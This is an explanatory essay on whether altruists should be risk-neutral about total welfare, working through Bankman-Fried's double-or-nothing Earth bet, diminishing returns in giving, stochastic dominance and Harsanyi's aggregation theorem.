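# Risk neutrality for altruists, double-or-nothing bets and what they imply for AI strategy

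## What does it mean to be risk-neutral about the world, and what was the double-or-nothing bet?

A risk-neutral person ranks options only by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. How widely the outcomes vary does not affect the ranking. Few people treat their own money this way, and few economists think they should. But some altruists think people who want to do good should choose the action with the highest expected total value for the world, even if it carries a larger chance of disaster. Taken literally, this view recommends some gambles with civilisation, which is why it comes up in arguments about how to build powerful AI.

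The best-known gamble of this kind comes from the economist Tyler Cowen's interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the trading firm Alameda Research and was running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time. Cowen recorded the interview on 6 January 2022 and announced it on his blog in March as *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, introduced Bankman-Fried to its listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and to projects aimed at the long-term future.

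In the 2022 Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Cowen first establishes that Bankman-Fried is a fairly pure Benthamite, a follower of Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of happiness over suffering. Cowen asks whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried replies, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then proposes a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asks whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

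Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes. He first said he was assuming that the two Earths sat in universes that do not interact. If they shared a universe, people from the first Earth might eventually have colonised the second planet anyway, so a duplicate would not really double the value. Cowen told him to hold all that constant. Bankman-Fried objected that one could hardly know that the offer was genuine, then set the doubt aside and agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen took this as acceptance and moved on to repeated play. He asked what chance there was that anything would be left, and whether he would not "St. Petersburg paradox" Bankman-Fried into nonexistence. (The St. Petersburg paradox is an old puzzle about a coin game with an infinite expected payoff that almost nobody would pay much to enter.) Bankman-Fried replied that this was not necessarily so: "Maybe you St. Petersburg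 paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He did not dispute that survival becomes less likely with every round, but pointed to the size of the prize in the rare case where every flip comes up right.

Cowen also asked Bankman-Fried where his utilitarianism reached its limits. Bankman-Fried declined to name a limit, but said that the math works nicely only while the numbers are finite, and that he did not know the right framework once infinite happiness was possible. So he professed doubts about the theory only in infinite cases, and a 49% chance of extinction did not make him doubt it.

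### The coin flip in court

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified against him on 10 October 2023. According to The Block's *Inside the trial* (2023), she said that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, so long as heads made it "more than twice as good". Weiss (2023), reporting for Fortune, has only "twice as good". The wording matters slightly because a fair coin flip between nothing and exactly double has the same expected value as leaving the world alone. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent to that bet, and would prefer to flip the coin only if heads made the world more than twice as good.

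Ellison also linked this attitude to Bankman-Fried's business decisions. According to Michigan Public's *She's the star witness against Sam Bankman-Fried. Her testimony was explosive* (2023), she recalled that he would risk losing $10 million on a coin flip for the chance of winning somewhat more. In 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into start-ups, and he went ahead even though her analysis found that this would make it "much less likely or almost impossible" for Alameda to repay its loans if lenders called them all in at once. Molly White's *The FTX trial, day five* adds that Ellison expected Alameda to need FTX customers' money in that event, and that she described him as readier than most people to take risks he thought had "positive EV" (expected value).

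A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years on 28 March 2024. In his defence, his lawyer told the court that he had acted with "math in his head" and without malice, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). The prosecutor Nicolas Roos replied that, if so, Bankman-Fried would do it again whenever he thought the mathematics justified it. Kaplan agreed with Roos, saying that Bankman-Fried had been "betting on expected value" at his companies, weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Fortune (2024) quotes Kaplan saying that the risk of Bankman-Fried doing something very bad in future was "not a trivial risk".

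Kaplan's most quoted line appears in Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*. He called Bankman-Fried "a man willing to flip a coin" over whether life and civilisation would survive, if the odds of avoiding catastrophe were imperceptibly better than even. That wording leaves out the prize, and nobody, risk-neutral or not, would accept a 49% chance of extinction merely because survival was slightly more likely. Bankman-Fried was tempted by the doubling, which Kaplan mentioned elsewhere in the same hearing. Cowen posted the judge's remark alongside the old transcript on his blog that month, under the heading *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

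All this is evidence about how Bankman-Fried talked, and perhaps about how he traded, but it does not establish that a theory of welfare caused a fraud. Prosecutors blamed greed, hubris and a habit of gambling with other people's money in the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). The verdict also did not depend on whether his bets were good. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that when an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, it held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however firmly he believed he might return it. Kaplan had made much the same point at sentencing, where White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes him as saying that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not get a lighter sentence for paying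 his victims back. The judge used the coin flip to predict what Bankman-Fried might do next, which leaves open whether the bet itself is a mistake.

### Expected value, utility, diminishing returns and dominance

Assessing the bet requires four technical ideas, the simplest of which is expected value. Suppose a vaccination drive has a 30% chance of saving 100 people and a 70% chance of saving 10. Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37 lives, although neither outcome saves exactly 37.

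Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is, but the word has two senses that are easy to confuse. Bentham used it for a real quantity, happiness minus suffering. In modern decision theory, it is a score inferred from a person's choices among gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed week's holiday and a coin flip between four weeks and none. If no holiday scores 0 and four weeks score 1, then one week must score 0.5, however much pleasure each would bring. In this second sense, cautious and reckless people can both maximise expected utility, because the scores already reflect their attitudes to risk, so being "risk-neutral in utility" commits a person to almost nothing. Bankman-Fried was making a stronger claim, that welfare comes in amounts we can add up independently of anyone's taste for gambling, and that a good person should maximise the expected amount.

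Money has diminishing returns when each additional dollar does less good than the one before. A charity's first $1 million might buy bed nets for the villages with the worst malaria and save 200 lives, while its second million goes to places with less malaria and saves 150. If the charity could bet its first million on a fair coin flip that pays $2 million or nothing, it should refuse, because the flip saves 175 lives on average (half of 350) and keeping the million saves 200. A charity can therefore be risk-neutral about lives and still turn down an even bet in dollars.

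In another interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host suggested that the richest people of the future would all be utilitarian philanthropists, since they have no diminishing returns on consumption to make them cautious. Bankman-Fried thought there was probably something in that, and added that people looking to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful "and maybe least successful". But philanthropists still face diminishing returns in the causes they fund, as the bed nets show, and how steep those are is a factual question about each cause.

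Stochastic dominance is a way to compare gambles without settling how much risk anyone should bear. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it has a higher chance. Say that plan A saves 10 people if a fair coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails, while plan B saves 30 on heads and 10 on tails. Both plans are certain to save at least 10 and have a one-half chance of saving at least 20, but only plan B has any chance of saving 30. Plan B therefore dominates, even though plan A does better on tails, and even a very risk-averse person who cares only about the number saved has reason to choose plan B.

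In Cowen's game, neither choice dominates the other. Declining guarantees at least one Earth, while playing cuts that chance to 51% but raises the chance of two Earths from zero to 51%. Something else has to decide between them, and the obvious candidate is attitude to risk.

### Risk in money, in the world and in one's own contribution

"Risk aversion" can mean at least three attitudes, and an altruist may have one without the others. For example, a donor might make one of three pledges to a region where next year is equally likely to be dry or wet. Without outside help, 1,000 people will survive a dry year and 1,200 a wet one. The donor pays for the seed programme in advance, and it helps only in a wet year. Drought relief spends money and helps people only in a dry year. The clinic saves the same number of people in either case but needs the donor's money only in a dry year, when its costs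 rise.

| Pledge | Donor pays (dry / wet) | Lives the donor saves (dry / wet) | People who survive (dry / wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed programme | $1m / $1m | 0 / 200 | 1,000 / 1,400 |
| Drought relief | $2m / $0 | 200 / 0 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Clinic | $2m / $0 | 100 / 100 | 1,100 / 1,300 |

On average, each pledge costs $1 million, saves 100 lives and leaves 1,200 survivors, so a donor who is risk-neutral about everything has no reason to prefer one over another.

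A donor who is averse only to risk in money chooses the seed programme because its cost is fixed. Money has diminishing returns for her, so giving up a second million would hurt her more than giving up the first. She does not mind that her gift may save nobody, or that the number of survivors can vary by 400.

A donor who is risk-averse about world outcomes prefers a sure level of total value to a gamble with the same expectation, and so pledges to drought relief. That pledge makes the total 1,200 whatever the weather. The donor accepts an even chance of saving no one, because in that case the rains will have made relief unnecessary.

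The clinic suits a donor with difference-making risk aversion, which means he is averse to risk in how much good his own action adds compared with doing nothing. He is sure to save 100 people. But the world as a whole is riskier than if he had funded drought relief, which would have narrowed the gap between good and bad outcomes.

The trial testimony mixed the first two of these attitudes, since the $10 million flip was about money and the flip for the world was about total value. Someone who is risk-neutral about the world may still have good reason to refuse the $10 million flip when it is only slightly favorable, if losing the money would harm the causes it supports more than winning would help them. The downside of the start-up investments also fell on lenders and customers, who had not chosen the gamble.

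Cowen's game doesn't distinguish between the other two attitudes. If the player declines the bet, there will certainly be one Earth. If he accepts, he either adds an Earth or removes one, so the spread in his contribution is the same as the spread in the total. A player with a strong enough aversion to either spread would decline. The two attitudes lead to different choices only when the world is uncertain whatever one does, as it is for the donor waiting on the weather.

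### The arithmetic of a single bet

Count the present Earth as one unit of value, two Earths as two, and extinction as zero. One round of the game is then worth

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths,

against 1 for declining. A risk-neutral person should regard the offer as exactly as good as a free and certain 2% improvement to the world, and should take it. The sum is correct, but it uses three assumptions.

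One assumption is that a second Earth doubles the value. With a 51% chance of winning, the bet has a negative expected value if the second Earth adds less than about 96% of what the first is worth. Bankman-Fried's caveat about interacting universes is a special case. If there were even a 2% chance that humanity would have settled the second planet anyway, at full value, declining the bet would be worth 1.02 Earths, the same as taking it.

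Assigning extinction a value of zero is also a choice. It sets the scale that gives "double" a meaning, and it treats the death of everyone alive as only an absence of value. Someone who thinks that killing eight billion people is bad in itself, in addition to the loss of their future, would assign a negative number. Even a slightly negative number makes taking the bet worse than declining it. At −0.05, the bet is worth about 0.996 Earths, which is less than the one Earth we would keep by declining.

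The case for taking the bet also assumes that only expected value matters. Someone could agree that success would double the world's value and extinction would reduce it to zero, and still give extinction more weight than its probability. If extinction counts for 0.51 and success for 0.49, the gamble is worth 0.98 times the world's current value.

Every one of these assumptions looks fragile at Cowen's odds, because the expected gain is only 2%. If the chance of winning were 90%, the expected value would be 1.8 Earths, and small doubts about the assumptions could not overturn the case for betting. To refuse that bet while ranking options by expected value, a person would have to think that a second Earth adds less than a ninth of the value of the first, that extinction is as bad as eight Earths are good, or some milder mixture of the two. Many people who believe none of these things would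 still refuse, because they object to ranking options by expected value.

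## Does being a small part of a large effort justify taking risks?

The case for risk neutrality usually starts with the money one person can give away, a much smaller stake than Cowen's second Earth. According to the smallness argument, an altruist should be risk-neutral because her resources are a tiny part of everything going into the causes she supports. Her wins and losses barely change how much good the next dollar does, so she can assume that twice the money does twice as much good.

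Carl Shulman made the argument in January 2012, in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?*. He imagines Sam, a Google software engineer who is tempted to found a company. Shulman cites a study of American start-ups with venture capital, whose founding teams made $9.2 million on average, although two-thirds ended up with shares worth less than $1 million. Someone who plans to spend the money on himself should value that gamble at far less than its average payoff. If every doubling of his wealth is equally good for him, the study estimates that the gamble is worth as much to him as a guaranteed $2 million, or less than $1 million on more cautious assumptions.

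But Sam also gives to charity. A tenth pair of shoes does him little good, while a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. Shulman concludes that Sam can often treat a sure donation of $1,000 as no better than a 1-in-10 chance of donating $10,000, as long as his gifts don't become huge relative to the cause.

Tomasik (2013) agreed about large charities that can easily expand. Sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, whatever the donor feels, so donors to these charities should be roughly risk-neutral. He recommended risk aversion for donors to small new charities, where the first grant may decide whether the project survives and later grants may pay for less qualified staff. Tomasik also doubted that he could spend a great fortune well, and guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. Even at the top of that range,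 a 1-in-500 chance of $1 billion would do only as much expected good as a sure $1 million, although it is worth $2 million on average.

Bankman-Fried applied the argument to a fortune in the tens of billions, in an interview that 80,000 Hours released in April 2022. He said that doing good has no diminishing returns, since "more good is more good". Money might eventually have diminishing returns, but he thought the world had good uses for at least $100 billion, because fighting a single tropical disease can take $1 billion a year. He completely agreed when his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

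It is hard to deny that more good is better, but how much good a second $10 billion would do is a factual question. That sum is not small compared with what everyone else spends on the causes Bankman-Fried favoured.

### Why small bets look linear

The mathematics behind the smallness argument is that a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Let V(W) be the good a cause does with W dollars in total, and suppose a donor can stake s of those dollars on double or nothing. She is indifferent when her chance of winning, p, satisfies

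p × V(W + s) + (1 − p) × V(W − s) = V(W).

If s is small, we can replace the curve near W with a straight line plus a slight bend, and the solution is approximately

p = 1/2 + (η/4) × (s/W).

Here η (eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. It is roughly the percentage by which an extra dollar becomes less useful when the cause's total funding rises by 1%. With linear returns, η = 0 and a donor accepts any bet with better than even odds. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, η = 1. For any given curve, the extra chance of winning a donor needs, beyond 50%, is proportional to s/W, the share of the cause's money at stake.

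Take a cause with $1 billion and logarithmic returns. A donor whose $1 million is part of that total will move the cause to $1.001 billion if she wins and $999 million if she loses. She needs only about a 50.025% chance of winning, so she is risk-neutral for practical purposes. The required chance climbs as the stake grows (these figures come from the exact equation, since the approximation breaks down for large bets):

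| Amount staked on double or nothing | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 50.025% |
| $10 million | 50.25% |
| $100 million | 52.5% |
| $500 million | 63.1% |
| $900 million | 78.2% |
| $990 million | 87.0% |
| $1 billion | no chance below certainty is enough |

The last row is so extreme because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes a cause with no money infinitely bad. That is seldom realistic. If value instead grew with the square root of money, a donor who controlled the whole billion would need a 71% chance of winning, still far above the 50% that a risk-neutral donor would need.

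### Bets in the billions

*Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin, 2022), written in November 2022 after FTX collapsed, corrects what Wiblin had written to promote the interview. He had told listeners that someone choosing between a sure $1 billion to donate and a 10% chance of $15 billion should take the gamble, and had called this "totally rational". He now leaned towards the sure $1 billion, because a $15 billion foundation would more than double the money going to the neglected causes Bankman-Fried cared about, and he expected its last grants to do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. He would still prefer a 10% chance of $15 million to a sure $1 million, because $15 million spread over several years would increase spending in those fields by less than 1%.

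With logarithmic returns, the better option in the billion-dollar case depends on how much money the causes already have. The sure $1 billion is better if they have less than about $11.5 billion, and the gamble is better if they have more. Wiblin thought $15 billion might multiply the funding by between two and five, which implies existing funding of about $4 billion to $15 billion, so either option could be better on his estimate.

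Misha Yagudin, replying to Wiblin, argued for the gamble. He roughly estimated that preferring the sure thing would make sense only if another $15 billion cut the good done by a marginal dollar to a third or less. He doubted this, partly because Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had not drastically changed its standard for global-health grants when its funds changed substantially. Wiblin conceded that one could make a plausible case for either option.

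Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, is more confident that returns fall at this scale. A few thousand dollars more may buy proportionately more mosquito nets, but no organisation is likely to absorb $1 billion just by doing more of the same. Constantin accepts that if returns were linear, a donor who maximises expected value should be indifferent to a fair double-or-nothing bet. Even then, Constantin objects to staking everything repeatedly, because the case for doing so depends on vanishingly unlikely winning streaks.

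Constantin also disagrees with Bankman-Fried's claim to Wiblin that founding FTX was an example of altruistic risk-taking. Bankman-Fried had given the exchange a 20% chance of success, but in Constantin's view the possible profits were so large, and the downside of an honest failure so limited, that a cautious and selfish founder would have taken the gamble too.

Losing everything can also be worse than never having had the money. Wiblin points out that once a foundation exists, people build organisations and careers around the grants they expect from it. If the foundation gambles away its endowment, they lose their funding with their work half-finished. The curve V(W) leaves out this harm because it depends only on how much money there is, not on what people were counting on.

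### Donors who win and lose together

Even a donor with only $1 million can't rely on the first row of the table, because it applies only if everyone else's money stays the same while she bets. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in 2013. His first reaction had been the smallness argument. But people tend to give in proportion to their incomes, and investors tend to hold similar assets. If markets do 10% better, a cause will have about 10% more money, whether it has a million donors or one.

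Suppose the other donors to a cause will have $1.5 billion if the stock market booms and $500 million if it slumps. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does three times as much good in the slump. A bet that gains a donor $1 million in a boom and loses her $1 million in a slump is worth making only if the chance of a boom is above about 75%, even though her stake is tiny compared with the others' funds. If she bets the same amount on a coin flip unrelated to the market, she needs only slightly better than even odds.

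Christiano rejected the smallness argument on these grounds, but he still thought altruists should favour shares. Shares have historically returned so much more than safer investments that even someone with logarithmic returns to money should hold a lot of them. Tomasik accepted Christiano's point but thought the effect was small. His example is a charity that relieves one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million, and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If a crash cuts its budget from $110 million to $90 million, an extra dollar does about 11% more good than before. Tomasik expected a crash to raise the value of money much more for an individual who loses her savings, so he still thought altruists should be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors.

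In 2023 the economist Philip Trammell took Christiano's objection further. He imagines a billionaire who should have 60% of his money in shares and 40% in bonds, and divides the money among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow that split, the last manager has no reason to put her million entirely in shares just because it is a thousandth of the total. Similarly, small donors who can all buy the same investments should aim for the mix that suits the cause as a whole. A small donor should take extra risk only if the others are taking too little.

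The right mix depends on how steeply returns fall. Most published estimates of η for people spending on themselves are above 1, and Trammell found most of the arguments for a lower figure in philanthropy unconvincing. But he accepted that returns fall more slowly for a donor willing to fund many causes, because once one cause is well funded she can move to the next. Under some assumptions, this cuts η by more than half.

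Trammell also accepts that a small donor like Shulman's engineer can be nearly neutral about a start-up's idiosyncratic risk, meaning risk unrelated to how other donors are faring, such as the chance that the product doesn't work. But technology start-ups also tend to rise and fall with the market, and by more than ordinary shares do. FTX collapsed in the same year that cryptocurrencies crashed and that Meta and Asana, the source of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, lost most of their value. Trammell thinks that if some members of a group of altruists start companies, the rest should hold especially safe assets to compensate. He concludes that altruists should invest only slightly more riskily than people investing for themselves.

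Several readers thought Trammell had underrated the case for risk. One, who worked at Open Philanthropy, shared his general caution but thought his curve was too steep. Open Philanthropy had estimated η at about 0.38 for the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which means that a 10% increase in spending makes an extra dollar about 3.8% less useful. At that figure, a donor would need about a 65% chance of winning to stake all of a cause's money on double or nothing. The same reader pointed out that many of the world's poorest people are supported by government budgets, foreign aid and subsistence farming, none of which moves much with share prices from year to year.

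Trammell replied that the 0.38 figure measures the effect of one funder spending more while nothing else changes. An investor also needs to know how much more valuable her money becomes when other donors, governments and the poor all have less. The Open Philanthropy reader thought it very unlikely that this correction would raise the figure above 1. Trammell accepted that the link between share prices and the incomes of the poor could be weak enough to justify more risk. Better data on that link would do much to settle the dispute.

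Settling this question would not tell us whether to play Cowen's game. Trammell assumes throughout that a philanthropist should maximise the expected amount of good, and he notes that his recommendations are all compatible with accepting a bet on the world at Cowen's odds. He could therefore agree with Bankman-Fried about Cowen's game while disagreeing with him about almost every investment.

### Small gambles in an uncertain world

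In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) makes a related argument about value itself. Nobody knows how much value the world contains apart from the effects of their own choices, and he calls this background uncertainty. He proves that when there is enough of it, a gamble with a higher expected value can stochastically dominate a safe option that it would not dominate without that uncertainty.

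His simplest example is a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble that saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and causes one death if it lands tails. If we consider this choice alone, neither option dominates, because the gamble has a better chance of saving two lives but also a greater chance of causing a death. Now suppose we care about the total value of the world, measured in lives, and are very unsure what that total will be.

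For any target total, the gamble lifts the world to the target if the background falls short by up to two lives and the coin lands heads. It drops the world below the target if the background exceeds it by less than one life and the coin lands tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching the target if the background is more likely to fall in the two-life stretch below it than in the one-life stretch above it. This is the case if the probabilities are spread out smoothly enough, because the stretch below is wider. Tarsney shows that the condition holds for every target if the probability density (how thickly the probability is packed around each total) never changes by more than a factor of two across any three-life interval. The gamble then dominates doing nothing, because it improves the chance of reaching every target.

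A little uncertainty about the background total is enough to bring a risk-averse person close to risk neutrality. In a second example, Tarsney assumes we are 95% sure that the background total is within 500 lives of our estimate, which is absurdly precise for a whole world. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%. If that chance is above about 25.226%, the gamble dominates doing nothing, meaning that accepting it gives a higher chance of reaching any given level of total value. Someone who is strongly risk-averse about world outcomes should therefore accept almost every version that a risk-neutral person would.

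The result holds only if the range of the gamble's payoffs is small compared with the spread of the background, and the probability of very high and very low totals doesn't fall too quickly as they get more extreme. An ordinary bell curve fails the second condition because its tails thin out faster and faster. The result also gives weaker support to long shots. If we keep dividing the chance of winning by ten and multiplying the prize by ten, the expected value stays the same, but eventually the gamble stops dominating. Tarsney welcomes this because it lets people turn down a minuscule chance of an astronomical prize.

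The background must also be independent of both the choice and the gamble's outcome. Christiano's objection to the smallness argument was about independence too. A bet that pays off only when the world is already doing well widens the gap between good and bad outcomes, and Tarsney's theorem doesn't cover it.

### When the stake is civilisation

In Cowen's game the background is part of the stake, because the bet multiplies Earth's worth by two or by zero rather than adding a modest amount to an independent total. Even if we know only that Earth's future is worth something, playing cuts the chance of keeping any of that value to 51%, so it can't dominate declining. Only value beyond Earth could serve as the background, and there would have to be a great deal of it. That possibility also matters to whether the value of the future can double.

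The smallness argument has the same problem. Its equation also describes attitudes to risk if W stands for the total value of the world instead of a cause's money. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of total value would need a 50.025% chance of winning to stake a thousandth of the world's value on double or nothing. A risk-neutral person would accept any chance above 50%, so the two would almost never disagree about a bet of that size. If the stake is the whole world, the risk-neutral person accepts at 51%, while the other refuses unless winning is certain. Since the two attitudes lead to nearly the same choices about small bets, the good sense of those choices is no evidence for being risk-neutral about the survival of civilisation.

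## Does equal concern for everyone require risk neutrality about total welfare?

Another argument for risk neutrality doesn't depend on the stakes being small. A benevolent person has no interests of her own to protect and cares equally about everyone else's. If she turns down a gamble that everyone affected would accept, it is hard to see whose interests her caution protects. The economist John Harsanyi turned this idea into a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

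The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. We can therefore give every outcome a utility score for that person and rank lotteries by their average score.
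2. The overall, or social, ranking of lotteries also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle for gambles.

If all three hold, the social value of an outcome is a positively weighted sum of the individual utilities, and the best lottery is the one with the highest expected sum.

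### The proof for two people

In a society of two people, Ann and Bob, let V(x, y) be the social value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is x and Bob's is y, with V(0, 0) = 0. Social value depends only on these utilities because, by the Pareto principle, two outcomes are equally good if each person has the same utility in both.

Now compare two ways of flipping a fair coin. In one, heads gives Ann 6 and Bob 4, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ann 6 and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob 4. Either way, Ann has an even chance of 6 and Bob has an even chance of 4. The two flips are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good overall. Since the social ranking obeys expected utility theory, each flip is worth the average of its outcomes:

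½ V(6, 4) + ½ V(0, 0) = ½ V(6, 0) + ½ V(0, 4).

V(0, 0) is zero, so V(6, 4) = V(6, 0) + V(0, 4). The same reasoning works for any other numbers, so social value is the sum of a part that depends only on Ann and a part that depends only on Bob.

It remains to show that Ann's part rises in proportion to her utility. Compare giving her 3 for certain with giving her an even chance of 6 or 0, while Bob stays at 0. Ann is indifferent, because that is what her scores mean, and Bob is unaffected. Society must be indifferent too, so V(3, 0) is half of V(6, 0). Other probabilities give the same result for other fractions, so Ann's part is a fixed weight times her utility. Bob's part works the same way, and

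V(x, y) = a × x + b × y.

This short proof works only if every combination of utilities is possible, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists as an assumption. Longer proofs don't need this assumption.

The theorem allows the weights a and b to differ. The weights mean little on their own, because the units of each person's scores are arbitrary. If we double all of Ann's scores and halve her weight, V stays the same. To get equal weights, we need a common scale, on which one unit is as large a benefit for Ann as for Bob. We also need impartiality, which means that an outcome is no better or worse if Ann and Bob swap scores. Then V(1, 0) equals V(0, 1), so a equals b.

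Harsanyi also gave a more direct argument for equal weights. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he imagines someone with an equal chance of being put in the place of any member of society. The expected utility of that prospect is the average of everyone's utility, so a rational chooser would want to maximize the average, which in a fixed population also maximizes the total. The philosopher John Rawls later proposed a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose the society whose worst-off member does best. Greaves points out that Harsanyi reached a different answer because he assumed standard decision theory.

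### Why there seems to be no room for extra caution

Suppose Ann and Bob will each have a utility of 8 unless a planner flips one fair coin for both of them. Heads would give each of them 18, and tails 0. The flip gives each an expected utility of 9, so both prefer it.

The planner, however, values outcomes by the square root of total utility, so total utility has diminishing returns for her. The sure thing has a total of 16, which she values at 4. The flip has a total of 36 or 0, which she values at 6 or 0, for an average of 3. She therefore rejects a gamble that both people affected by it want.

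Ann's and Bob's scores already reflect their own caution. If each person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars, each is choosing between a sure $64,000 and an even chance of $324,000 or nothing. Both would refuse to stake the $64,000 on a fair double-or-nothing bet. The planner has added more caution to theirs.

Her caution also depends on whether Ann and Bob win and lose together, although neither has a personal stake in that. Suppose instead that heads gives Ann 18 and Bob 0, while tails gives Ann 0 and Bob 18. Each faces the same chances as before, but the total is now certain to be 18. The planner values that total at about 4.24, so she accepts the bet.

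The planner could reply that the Pareto principle has exceptions. Greaves cites economists who think we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. Ann and Bob might both want to bet on a race because each is sure of winning, and their agreement would be a poor reason to let them. This objection doesn't apply here, because everyone accepts that the coin is fair. Relaxing the principle slightly would not help the planner much, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations still leave a social ranking close to a weighted sum.

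### Fair chances and equal outcomes

The most familiar moral objections to the theorem are also about how people's fortunes fit together. Suppose a prize is worth 1 unit of utility to whoever gets it, and consider three ways of handing it out with a fair coin:

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wins for certain | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The coin picks one winner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
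| Both win or both lose | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

All three have an expected total of 1, so with equal weights Harsanyi has to call them equally good.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that letting the coin pick the winner is better than giving Ann the prize, because it gives Bob a fair chance. That judgement conflicts with expected utility theory for society, which implies that if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to win, a coin flip between those outcomes can be no better than either. A common reply is to count fairness as part of each outcome. Losing a fair draw may be less bad for Bob than being passed over, in which case losing the coin flip should count as more than 0 for him. This reconciles Diamond's judgement with the theorem, but it requires the value of an outcome to depend on how it came about.

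Other critics accept expected utility for society but reject the Pareto principle. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) discusses Roger Myerson's comparison between a coin flip that picks one winner and a flip that makes Ann and Bob win or lose together. Ann and Bob have the same chances either way, but Marc Fleurbaey and others argue that society may prefer the shared fate because it is certain to avoid inequality. The case for overruling people's preferences is that a planner can know something they don't. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 5 each for certain or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both prefer the flip, which is worth 5.5 to each of them. But a planner who cares about equality knows that the flip will leave one of them with 11 and the other with 0, and she could prefer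 5 each whichever way the coin lands.

This is a serious objection to Harsanyi, but it doesn't support the planner who is cautious about totals. She ranks the shared fate last in the table because it is the only option in which the total can fall to zero, while Fleurbaey ranks it above letting the coin pick a winner. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) cites Fleurbaey among those who restrict the Pareto principle to gambles that leave people equally well off however they turn out. The gamble that gave Ann and Bob 18 each or 0 each was of that kind, so egalitarians who accept that restricted principle should accept the gamble. Extinction leaves no inequality either, so disliking unequal outcomes is no reason to fear it more than its probability warrants.

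### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned what Harsanyi's utilities measure. Harsanyi showed that society should add up utilities, but these are scores derived from the ranking of gambles, and his theorem doesn't show that they measure how well people's lives go.

Suppose we can measure happiness directly. *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) defines lifetime well-being as the sum of a person's utility at each moment, which makes no reference to gambles. Suppose also that Ann and Bob are each indifferent between 25 units of happiness for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. Their utilities might then be the square roots of their happiness. Now society must choose between giving each of them 40 units for certain and flipping one coin that gives both of them 100 or both of them none. Ann and Bob both prefer the sure thing, which gives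 each a utility of about 6.3, compared with an expected utility of 5 from the coin flip. Harsanyi's planner adds up their utilities, so she also prefers the sure thing, even though it gives a total of 80 units of happiness and the coin flip gives an expected total of 100. She satisfies every condition of the theorem and is still risk-averse about total happiness.

To get Bankman-Fried's position from Harsanyi's theorem, one also has to show that people should be risk-neutral about their own welfare. Sen thought nothing obliged us to use Harsanyi's scores when we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while refusing the name, and called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

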